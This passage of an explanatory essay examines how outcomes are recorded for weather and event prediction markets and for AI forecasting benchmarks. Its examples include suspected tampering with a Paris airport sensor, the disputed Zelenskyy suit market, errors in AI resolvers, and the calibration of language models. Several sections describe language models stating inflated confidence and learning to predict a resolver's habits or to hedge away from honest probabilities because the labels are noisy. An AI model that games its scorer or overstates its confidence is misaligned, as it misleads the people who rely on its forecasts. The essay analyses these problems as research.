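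Other parts of the definition can't explain much either. Rounding to a whole degree adds at most half a degree of error, and the average squared error is about 0.08, so even traders who foresaw the rounding perfectly would gain only 6% of the 1.34. The extra hour of standard time matters only on the few summer days when the high falls between midnight and 1 a.m.

A constant difference between the NBM's forecasts and the station's readings would matter more. Crosier did not correct the NBM for its average error, and an offset of about 1.2°F would account for the market's whole lead at 11 a.m. The market leads the weighted combination of the six forecasts, which corrects for such offsets, by only 3.1%. However, a simple average of the six without this correction did slightly better than the weighted combination. The offsets were therefore probably small, and combining several forecasts seems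 to have reduced the market's lead.

Changes in the NBM's forecasts also suggest that traders know something about the weather itself. By the NBM's final bulletin, its forecast had closed an average of 15% of the gap with the market's. If the two differed only in how they defined a high, we wouldn't expect new weather data to move the NBM's forecast toward the market's.

I think knowledge of the contract explains little of the 3% lead over the combined forecasts and probably only a small part of the 10% lead over the NBM. A power company choosing a forecast should pay more attention to the 3% lead, since it can combine the public forecasts at little cost. It should also ask whether the temperature at Central Park, including at midnight, determines its customers' electricity demand.

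### The Paris airport sensor

Polymarket, a blockchain-based rival of Kalshi, settled bets on the highest temperature in Paris with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the French weather service. In April 2026 Météo-France reported that someone might have interfered with the station's thermometer, whose readings forecasters normally can't influence.

On the evening of April 6, the temperature there suddenly rose by about 4°C. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), a second, larger jump occurred on April 15. The temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the station's reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

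The second jump almost certainly happened on April 15, the date given by DL News and by Insurance Journal, which also gives the station's readings. Mealha dates it to April 19 in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, probably confusing it with the day Polymarket began to use another station, at Paris-Le Bourget airport.

Unlikely bets paid off on both days. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who staked $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398. The trader paid about half a cent for each dollar of winnings, so the price implied a chance of around 0.5%. Insurance Journal describes this as a bet that 18°C would *not* be the day's highest temperature. Since 18.8°C would round to 19, the settlement figures apparently either left out the decimals or missed the afternoon peak. Mealha reports that a user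 made almost €30,000 on April 6 by betting on more than 21°C when most traders expected 18°C.

The jumps, the payments, the change of station and Météo-France's complaint to the airport police are established. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that the agency confirmed to CNN that it had filed the complaint, which was for tampering with an automated data system. The agency told DL News that it had acted on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump.

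The allegation of deliberate interference is well supported but unproven. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who monitors the station for insurance contracts, considers it a fact that someone manipulated the data. The public evidence does not show who did it or whether the winning traders were involved. The story that someone used a hair dryer or a lighter comes from online forums.

Météo-France said at the end of August that the investigation was still under way (Claims Journal, *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You*, 2026). France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July (Lellouche, *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*, 2026), but that order was part of a campaign against illegal betting and does not settle the sensor case.

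Polymarket neither cancelled the contracts nor refunded the losing bets. This is defensible because the rule named one sensor, and that sensor did record the high temperature. But the outcomes can mislead anyone who uses them to score forecasts. A forecaster who gave a 0.5% chance of a high above 18°C on April 15 would get a Brier score of 0.99, even though they may have predicted the weather in Paris very well. If the sensor was heated, a scorer should correct the outcome using nearby stations or discard the question. Polymarket has suspended other contracts while clarifying their rules.

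Kalshi's grounds for delay are based on comparing the report with the highs in the station's METARs. That comparison would probably not have caught the jump, because a heated sensor would produce the same false high in both. A comparison with nearby stations would have been more useful.

### A different source for the same question

On August 27, 2026, The Weather Company, which owns weather.com, announced that Kalshi would use its data to settle weather contracts. Its system takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. Claims Journal reports that the company checks readings against nearby stations and weather models and rejects physically implausible values. These checks make tampering harder, but they also change the event being predicted, because the contract now pays on a temperature that the company has accepted. The checks might reject a real but very local extreme.

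Sources disagree about whether the daily contracts switched to The Weather Company's data. Crosier ended the study on August 12 because Kalshi then changed its source from the National Weather Service to The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, also found notes on the daily New York market announcing the change, effective August 14. But on December 3, Kalshi's help page still stated that daily contracts settle on the Weather Service's report and that only hourly contracts use The Weather Company's data.

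The notes on the market are better evidence for August, because Kalshi tells traders on the help page to check each market's own rules. The notes don't show which source Kalshi used in December. Kalshi may have changed back or may not have updated the help page. The version of Kalshi's *NHIGH* filed with the US regulator lets the exchange name a new source, even after trading has begun, if something affects the reliability or transparency of the old one. The safest course is to save each contract's rules along with its price.

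A researcher who combined prices from before and after August 14 without checking the source could be treating two different events as one because they share a title. Kalshi describes the 1:00 a.m. start of the summer day as a feature of the Weather Service's report, so the day could also cover different hours under a new source. The Weather Company says it produces each value by a documented method, but the value may come from one official station or from several sources. The company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts, so it has a commercial interest in the markets whose outcomes it supplies.

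Kalshi's own descriptions of the hourly contracts also differ. The help page refers to The Weather Company's temperature at the coordinates of a named station, such as Chicago's O'Hare airport. *Get Weather Index*, Kalshi's guide for programmers, describes a city index that Kalshi calculates every minute from several stations. The index excludes readings that fail its checks and can use an official airport weather report (METAR) when a station's normal reading is missing.

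An index of several stations is harder to manipulate. If it were a simple average of five, a false jump of 5°C at one station would raise it by only 1°C, even if no check caught the error. But traders can't read the index off a single thermometer, and it is reported to a hundredth of a degree, which is far more precise than anyone's knowledge of how warm a city is.

### Contracts on a square kilometre

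In November 2026 Kalshi began offering weather contracts for areas as small as one square kilometre, according to CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026). A user asks for a price on a particular contract, professional traders make offers, and the user can accept one.

These contracts can fit a buyer's needs much better than one on Central Park. Will Brackett, Kalshi's head of partnerships, gives the example of a construction crew that plans to pour concrete at 3 p.m. and may face penalties if rain delays it. The crew needs a contract that pays out for rain at the building site, not at an airport 20 km away.

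Finding out what happened in a given square is harder. The contiguous United States covers about eight million square kilometres. Even if all 400,000 personal stations in The Weather Company's network were there, each in a different one-kilometre square, they would cover only 5% of it. For most squares, someone would have to estimate the outcome from radar, a weather model or stations elsewhere, so the buyer would be betting partly on how the estimate is made.

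If the square contains a personal weather station, the bet may depend on one cheap instrument in someone's garden. The person asking for the contract can choose the place, and could pick a square with a sensor they can tamper with. Professional traders will presumably charge more for that risk, making the price a less accurate estimate of the chance of rain.

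## Tests that ask AI systems about future events

A number from a named source settles a bet on a city's temperature. Tests of AI forecasters also ask about wars, court cases and product launches, where someone has to read the news and decide whether the event happened. Each test item has a question, a resolution rule that names a source, a probability from the model and a recorded outcome.

FABench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, has 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of July 1, 2026. One asks whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the American football season on September 9. The answer is based on the league's official final score. A Seahawks win in overtime counts as a yes and a tie as a no, and the question stays unresolved if the teams don't finish the game by midnight Pacific time. The model may use only information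 published before July 1.

AI agents wrote 254 of the questions, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. A second agent checked that each agent-written question had an unambiguous rule and was still open on July 1. This agent belonged to the same model family as the writers. It had no web search, so it could catch vague wording but not a source that had stopped publishing. Wang and colleagues discarded 31 of 292 candidate questions and left out 7 more that remained unresolved.

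A model can forecast the wrong event even when the rule is clear. One question asked whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. In the research traces that Wang and colleagues examined, the models found the long production schedule of a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. The Mint released a $1 coin in time, and the models scored badly because they had in effect forecast a narrower event than the question described.

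The comparison with human forecasters also has a mismatch. It uses Polymarket prices for 54 questions, of which 33 came from the site and 21 were agent-written questions that matched a contract on the same event. Only two of those 21 contracts had exactly the same rule as the question. The other 19 used a different source or treated postponements differently, so the price was a forecast of a slightly different event. Sources usually agree and postponements are rare, so the effect is probably small.

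Small effects can still matter because the leading models' scores are very close. The two best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have Brier scores of about 0.173 and 0.176. With 287 questions, correcting one wrong outcome could close that gap if the two models' forecasts on that question were 48 percentage points apart.

### How often the recorded outcome is wrong

Bosse and colleagues give the most detailed public figures on errors. In autumn 2025 their AI agents turned news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents rated each draft for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an agent could later find the answer. The researchers kept only drafts with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions written to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

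In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for the answer to each question. Two had the same prompt, and the third had a different one. If the three did not all agree, a fourth agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, decided the answer. The agents recorded 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each. The agents had made four errors. They resolved one question as yes that should have been no, resolved another as no that should have been yes, and answered two that had no fair answer. The expert annulled those two and a third, which the agents had caught. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one of the three, and the sources that the rule allowed did not publish the data for the other two.

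| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be annulled | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1–8.4% |
| Wrongly resolved, including missed annulments | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6–9.8% |

The estimates are above 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one flawed and one sound question to the sample.

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with Metaculus, a forecasting website with human-written questions, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because the interval for the AI-written questions reaches 8.4%, and outside forecasters who rated 149 of them judged 12 (8%) to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The Metaculus figure also counts only questions that were annulled. The agents annulled 0.3% of the AI-written questions, but that rate mostly reflects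 their reluctance to annul.

If the 3.9% figure is right, about 58 of the 1,499 questions had no fair answer, but the agents annulled only 5. All five annulments came from Opus. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions but would not have annulled any by themselves. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the rule allows the source. The prompt probably contributed, since the published version calls for a "True" or "False" answer, requires an extremely literal reading of the rule and does not list annulment as an option.

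*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar error rate, below 5%, for 2,621 questions generated from news articles and resolved with an AI search service.

### When a search finds nothing

An agent can resolve a question as yes if it finds one reliable report that the event happened. Resolving a question as no is harder, because newspapers rarely report that something did not happen. Agents therefore tend to resolve a question as no when their search finds no report of the event.

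Inferring from a lack of news that an event didn't happen is sensible for famous events. If the United States had attacked Greenland, as Bosse and colleagues put it, we would have heard. The inference fails for obscure events. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under either of two executive orders. The answer was in a database, and most agents struggle with pages that require them to fill in a search form. The Gemini agents found no news of such additions and got the question wrong.

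Another question was whether the US transport department would list any of that year's road-safety grants on its website within a set period. Gemini found a "last updated" date inside the period on the current page and gave an answer. Opus either correctly treated the current page as insufficient evidence or found archived copies from the right dates.

Because of this habit, events that happened are often recorded as no, while the reverse error is rare. The recorded share of yes outcomes is therefore too low, which makes accurate forecasts look too high. In this study, the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. Missed events can explain only a little of that gap, so the models did overestimate how likely the events were. To explain the whole gap for even the lowest average, about 8 in every 100 questions would have to be real events recorded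 as no, and the hand check found one.

### What random errors do to the scores

In the simplest case, the recorded outcome is wrong at random, at the same rate *e* for every question. Let y be the true outcome and p the forecast. If the record is wrong, the forecast gets the penalty for 1 − y instead of y, and its Brier score changes by

(p − (1 − y))² − (p − y)² = (2p − 1)(2y − 1)

Averaged over all questions, the expected score therefore rises by *e* times the mean of (2p − 1)(2y − 1). That product is large and positive when the forecast was confident and correct:

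| Forecast | What happened | Score with the right record | Score with the wrong record | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | +0.90 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 | +0.40 |
| 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 95% | No | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −0.90 |

Random errors in judging whether an event happened worsen the best forecasters' scores the most and push everyone's scores closer together. They don't change the score of a forecaster who always says 50%, and they improve the score of one who is confidently wrong.

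The formula is simpler for a calibrated forecaster. Among all questions with forecast p, the average of 2y − 1 is 2p − 1, so the mean product is the mean of (2p − 1)². This equals 1 − 4B, where B is the forecaster's true Brier score, so the rise is *e*(1 − 4B).

In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, a gap of 0.015. If both models were calibrated and all of the estimated 4.9% of errors were random flips of the outcome, their true scores would have been about 0.106 and 0.124. The errors would have added 0.028 to Gemini's score, almost twice the gap, and 0.025 to GPT-5's. This overstates the effect, because half of the errors in the hand check were questions that should have been annulled, which have no true outcome to flip. If 2% of outcomes were flipped, the errors would have added about 0.010 and 0.009.

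Random errors therefore make the absolute scores unreliable but are unlikely to change the ranking. At an error rate of 4.9%, about 73 outcomes would be wrong. These errors could produce the whole gap between the two models only if they all favoured Gemini and the models' forecasts were about 15 percentage points apart on average. Random errors would favour each model about equally often.

### Why cautious forecasts can beat honest ones

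Random errors also change which forecast gets the best score. The effect is strongest under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. If the record shows yes, the penalty is 0.05 for a forecast of 95%, 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%, and infinite for a forecast of 0%. One wrong record can therefore greatly worsen the average score of a forecaster who was rightly confident.

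Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, work out a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each outcome flips with probability η. An event with true probability p then has a recorded "yes" with probability

A = η + (1 − 2η)p

An honest forecaster reports p and expects a penalty of −A ln p − (1 − A) ln(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p, this comes to ½ + η. Another forecaster "clamps" the forecasts, raising any below a limit t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. The average penalty is then

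½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

At t = 0, this expression equals the honest forecaster's penalty and has slope −2η, so a little clamping improves the score whenever there are any errors. Setting the slope to zero gives the best limit, t = 2η/(1 + 2η). At that limit, the clamped forecaster's penalty is lower than the honest forecaster's by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive whenever η is above zero.

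With a 5% error rate, the best limit is 9.1%, and clamping lowers the average penalty from 0.550 to 0.545. The reduction is small because few questions in this example have probabilities near 0 or 1. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the average penalty is 0.353 for reporting 0.1% and 0.213 for reporting 9.1%. A benchmark with many near-certain questions and a few wrongly recorded outcomes would therefore give better scores to models that avoid probabilities near 0 or 1.

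The Brier score has a milder form of the same weakness. The best report for the same event is A, or 5.1%, but the honest report of 0.1% raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025.

### Errors that point the same way

When a rule has two readings, whoever resolves the question has to choose one, and will probably choose the same one for similar questions later. The errors caused by ambiguity are then biased in one direction, not random.

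Suppose 36 of a benchmark's 1,499 questions use a phrase such as "announce a deal", which could mean either a signed agreement or a public statement, and the resolver always requires a signature. One model forecasts 10% on each of them, treating a signature as necessary. Another forecasts 80%, treating a public statement as enough. If the public statements come but the signatures don't, all 36 questions resolve to no. The first model scores 0.01 on them and the second scores 0.64, although both may have predicted the politics equally well. These 36 questions alone produce a gap of 0.015 between the models' average scores.

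Adding more questions of the same kind does not help. With ten times as many questions and the same share of them ambiguous, the gap would still be 0.015, but it would look more certain because the confidence interval would be narrower. Bosse and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. But resampling reuses the same recorded outcomes, so it cannot detect errors in them that favour one model.

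Gemini 3 Pro was the top forecaster in the study, and three of the four agents that resolved the questions also ran on it. If it tends to interpret vague rules in a particular way, it may have had an advantage in predicting how those agents would resolve the questions. Nothing in the results shows that this happened. A simple test would be to have other companies' models resolve the same questions and see whether Gemini 3 Pro's lead changes.

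### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Polymarket's best-known dispute about wording was over the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that the market would resolve to yes if Ukraine's president was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between May 22 and June 30, 2025. The source for deciding the outcome was a "consensus of credible reporting", according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*.

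On June 24 Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore a dark jacket and trousers, which seemed to be made of the same fabric, to a NATO summit. The BBC wrote that he had swapped military fatigues for a "black suit", and several other major outlets called it a suit. Some traders objected that the outfit lacked a tie and other traditional features.

Polymarket leaves such decisions to UMA, a blockchain system in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. If nobody disputes the proposal in time, it stands. Otherwise, the owners of UMA's digital tokens vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the suit market first came out as yes on July 1 and was then disputed. It also reports that UMA had decided in a May market that a similar outfit was not a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that 93% chose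 no in the final vote and that the market resolved to no on July 8, after $242 million of trading.

| | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed event, for a forecaster who used the word loosely | Zelenskyy wears something most people would call a suit | Probably yes |
| Criterion event | Credible reports agree that he wore a suit | Yes on the press evidence, but the rule did not define "suit" |
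| Recorded event | UMA's voters decide that he wore a suit | No |

A forecaster who said 70% in early June, expecting Zelenskyy to dress up for the summit, has a Brier score of 0.49 by the recorded outcome and 0.09 by the press reports. One who said 15% because UMA had been strict in May scores 0.02 by the recorded outcome and 0.72 by the press reports. The first forecaster has the better case under the rule as written, which relied on press reports and not on the voters' own idea of a suit. Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

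After June 24 everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn, so the price no longer measured uncertainty about his clothes. The "yes" shares stayed below 20 cents in the final period because traders expected UMA to follow its earlier decision. A researcher who used those prices as the human forecast would be testing AI models against traders' expectations of UMA's decision. Dates cause a similar problem because the vote came two weeks after the summit. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the rule.

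Large sums of money do not prevent such disputes. Li, Li and Cong (2026) built the benchmark in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* from 3,000 Polymarket questions, assuming that financial settlement "filters out ambiguous, unverifiable, or trivially-known questions". They also showed the models each question without the rule for resolving it, so a model asked about the suit could not have known that press reports were supposed to decide the answer.

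Sometimes the format of a record makes it inaccurate, however the question is worded. Organizers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, but Polymarket's system could mark only one of them as "true", as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out.

Formal disputes are rare. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4%. At that rate, 3,000 random questions would include about 12 disputed ones. This is a minimum for the number of doubtful outcomes, because a doubtful outcome goes undisputed unless someone cares enough to risk a deposit.

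### Clearer rules

Most disputes about wording look avoidable afterwards. The checklist that Bosse and colleagues gave their ambiguity-checking agent covers the usual causes:

- Define every key term or link to an authoritative definition.
- Give each deadline a year and a time zone.
- State whether a threshold includes the number itself, as in "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".
- Look for technicalities that could produce an answer contrary to the spirit of the question.
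- Choose a source whose content needs no interpretation, so that ten people who read it would broadly agree on the outcome.

A precise rule can miss what people want to know. Defining a suit as "a matching jacket and trousers with a collared shirt and a tie" would have made it easy to settle the market on whether Zelenskyy would wear one. But people mostly wanted to know whether he would give up his wartime clothes for a formal occasion, and he could have done that without a tie. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a training question with the same drawback. The question is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a written ceasefire agreement, and informal understandings don't count. If both armies stopped shooting without signing anything, the answer would be no, though an aid agency planning a convoy would care much more about whether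 the shooting had stopped than whether an agreement had been signed.

A strict rule about sources can also cause failures. Two questions in the hand check failed because their permitted sources did not publish the data. A looser rule might have allowed an answer from another source.

Disputes are also hard to predict. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes mostly come from later developments, such as conflicting reports, rather than from the wording. That conclusion is a little too strong, because these models may only have been bad at spotting weak wording, and the "suit" dispute came from both a gap in the rule and an unexpected outfit. Still, a writer who reviews only the text will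 miss many future disputes.

### Annulment

A scorer can withdraw a question that has no fair answer. This is clearly right when a shutdown stops the data or when someone may have tampered with the instrument, as with the airport sensor in Paris. The objection is that withdrawing questions removes hard cases. A benchmark that drops every unclear outcome measures how well a model predicts events with clear outcomes, but users may need help with the unclear ones. The benchmark also gives no credit to a model that predicted the cause of the problem, such as a shutdown.

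Annulment can also bias calibration. Suppose searches on 100 questions show that 25 events happened and 60 did not, and find nothing about the other 15. If five of the 15 happened, the true rate is 30%. Annulling the 15 gives 25/85, or 29%, while counting them as no gives 25%. If none of the 15 happened, the true rate is 25%, so counting them as no is correct and annulling them gives a rate that is too high. The better policy depends on how likely it is that an event of that kind would go unreported. It makes sense to count an empty search as a no for an invasion, but to annul the question for an obscure grant unless someone can check the original records.

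### Several resolvers

A single resolver can be wrong, so one option is to ask several and take a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using three AI models that all read the same search results.

| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's outcome |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
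| Debate between the models | About 76% |
| Only cases where all three agreed with high confidence (47% of questions) | 97.9% |

If three resolvers were each right 82% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. In practice, voting raised accuracy by only one percentage point because the models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. Sharing the search results probably raised those correlations. Debate lowered accuracy because models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models argued for confidently.

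Bosse and colleagues similarly found that their agents disagreed more often when their prompts differed. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted one on about 100. Varying the prompt therefore exposed more doubtful cases, and varying the model and the sources would probably expose still more.

Disagreement between resolvers is most useful for flagging questions that need checking. The last row of the table suggests that it is sensible for people to check only the questions that the models dispute and accept the models' answers to the rest. But unanimous agreement does not prove that an answer is correct, since all the models may misread the question in the same way. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the best model matched UMA's decision in 232 of 259 disputed markets. That makes it a good predictor of UMA's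 votes, but its answer is wrong if it matches voters who misread a rule.

### A score for each reading

A scorer can calculate results under each reading instead of choosing one. In the suit market, that means scoring the forecasts once with the outcome as yes and once with it as no. If one model beats another both times, the ambiguity doesn't affect which one ranks higher. If the order changes, readers should know that the ranking depends on a disputed definition.

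A scorer who needs a single number can average the two Brier scores, weighting each by the share of reasonable readers who would choose that outcome. The best forecast is then the share who would say yes, by the mismatch formula given earlier. Once the clothes are known, a model that predicts an even split among readers does best by answering 50%.

The objection is that a forecaster gave one probability for one reading of the event, so scoring it under another reading penalizes them for a question they did not answer. A scorer who lists the readings afterwards can also pick the ones that favour a preferred model. Both problems are smaller if the test designers list the readings in advance and request a probability for each, such as one for "major news agencies call it a suit" and another for "UMA resolves the market to yes". This requires more forecasts, and nobody can anticipate every reading.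 It is still the best of the four remedies for questions where a dispute is foreseeable, because it keeps the hard case and shows what each forecast was about. For other questions, publishing a hand check of a random sample would at least let readers see how large the problem is.

### Training on recorded outcomes

Developers now use resolved questions to train AI forecasters as well as to test them. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question. They used a proper scoring rule to compare each answer's probability with the outcome that a separate resolver had recorded, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Training with the logarithmic score reduced its calibration error from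 11 to 4 percentage points.

A proper scoring rule rewards the best forecast of the recorded outcome, so the model learns to predict the record. If the errors in the record are random, it learns to avoid forecasts near 0% or 100%. Suppose an event did not happen and two answers gave it 5% and 25%. If the outcome is recorded correctly, the 5% answer's Brier penalty is 0.03 below the average of the two. If the resolver wrongly records a yes, the 25% answer's penalty is 0.17 below the average. One wrong outcome therefore pushes the model more than five times as hard as one correct outcome, in the opposite direction. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, the pushes balance at a forecast of 5% for events that never happen.

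If the resolver's errors are systematic, the model learns the resolver's habits. It might learn that obscure events usually count as no, or that UMA interprets the word "suit" strictly. Turtel and colleagues excluded questions without an unambiguous answer, which removes some of these cases but not the ones where a resolver was confidently wrong. After training, the models gave low probabilities more often than before. They should learn to do this from a set where only 27% of the questions resolved yes, but they would also learn it from a resolver that recorded no whenever a search found nothing. The test questions were resolved by the same procedure, so the improved scores don't show whether the models got better at predicting events or at predicting the resolver. Learning the resolver's habits is useful for a trading program, because the resolver decides who gets paid, but it is a source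 of error for a government that wants to know what will happen.

Even correctly recorded outcomes are a noisy training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) compared rewards based on yes-or-no outcomes with rewards based on the true underlying probability. In most cases the randomness in the outcomes harmed training, and using the true probability was about four standard deviations better. Nobody knows the true probability of a real political event, so developers must rely on large numbers of outcomes, and incorrectly recorded outcomes add to the noise.

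Evidence from mathematics also suggests that errors in the answer key affect what models learn. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses in accuracy when 20–30% of the answers were wrong, and no clearly safe level of noise. The models' reasoning also became shorter, noticeably so at 10% noise. Forecasting datasets seem to have a smaller share of wrong outcomes, and mathematics problems have definite answers, so the effect may differ in size for forecasting.

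Developers could also keep the disagreement in the training data. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) trains models on the whole spread of human annotators' answers instead of a single label, with extra weight on the most ambiguous examples. The trained models matched people's answers more closely and had higher ordinary accuracy when tested on recognizing emotions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A forecasting version could reward a model for how close its forecast is to the share of resolvers who said yes. The resolvers would need to have the same facts, because a disagreement caused by a failed database search isn't evidence that the question is ambiguous.

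## Tests of whether language models are calibrated and honest

Language models can also give probabilities for their own answers. A model asked when Barack Obama was born may reply "August 4, 1961" and add that it is 80% sure. Researchers can test the calibration of these probabilities as they do for forecasts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this needs only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each answer. As with forecasts, the score and the judgment can refer to different events.

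### What "80% sure" refers to

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, discuss a question about the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon: how many stars could she classify per hour by 1913? The reference answer is 200. One model replied that she could classify three per minute, or 180 per hour. If it had added that it was 80% sure, the 80% could have been the probability of any of these events:

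- Cannon really could classify about 180 stars per hour.
- The answer matches the reference answer.
- A grader will accept the answer.
- The model would give the same answer if asked again.

An answer can easily be true without matching the reference answer. For example, 180 may be true, but it doesn't match a reference answer of 200. When Haas and colleagues ran an automatic grader ten times, it often graded answers of this type inconsistently.

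Much of the work on this subject starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and introduced two measures. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, which it is trained to predict from the question alone.

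| Method | How researchers get the number | Event it describes most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number | Depends on the prompt, which may not name an event |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | The answer is true |
| P(IK) | Trained prediction from the question | The model's answer will be marked correct |
| Likelihood | Probability of generating the answer's words | The model writes exactly these words |
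| Agreement among samples | Ask several times and count matching answers | The model would give this answer again |

Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. To train P(IK), they took 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them by comparing their text with the reference answer. The model therefore learned to predict whether its answers would match the reference text, which is close to what most tests record but isn't quite the same as knowing the answer. The paper also gives the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random will be right about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) should be 75% even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

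The likelihood of a particular answer can understate a model's confidence, because a model can be certain of a fact and unsure how to phrase it. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by showing models lettered options, and their largest models were well calibrated in this format. However, the probability a model gives an option is only the chance that it is the best of those listed. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", the model had to judge whether any option was right, and both accuracy and calibration became much worse.

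P(True) is computed separately for each answer, so the probabilities for rival answers may total more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) often found such totals when it asked a small open model about ten candidate answers to each trivia question. The total cannot correctly exceed 1 if the answers exclude each other, but some answers, such as "1961" and "August 4, 1961", can both be true. Agreement among samples can mislead in a different way, because a model that repeats a popular misconception every time has perfect agreement despite always being wrong.

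### How well calibrated current models are

Language models were overconfident in most of the recent tests, but the amount depended on the model and the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 88% across all question sets, and they were right only 58.6% of the time on a set of law-school reasoning problems. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

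*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The largest gap comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. The calibration error of 51.3 points nearly equals the difference between those two averages, so the model was too confident at nearly every level of confidence it stated. Grading cannot plausibly explain this gap, because graders would have had to reject five of every six valid solutions. The 16-point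 gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is small enough that grading is worth checking as an explanation.

### One question with two right answers

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) uses the first Harry Potter film to show that "When did the movie come out?" has two defensible answers. The film premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and opened in British and American cinemas on November 16.

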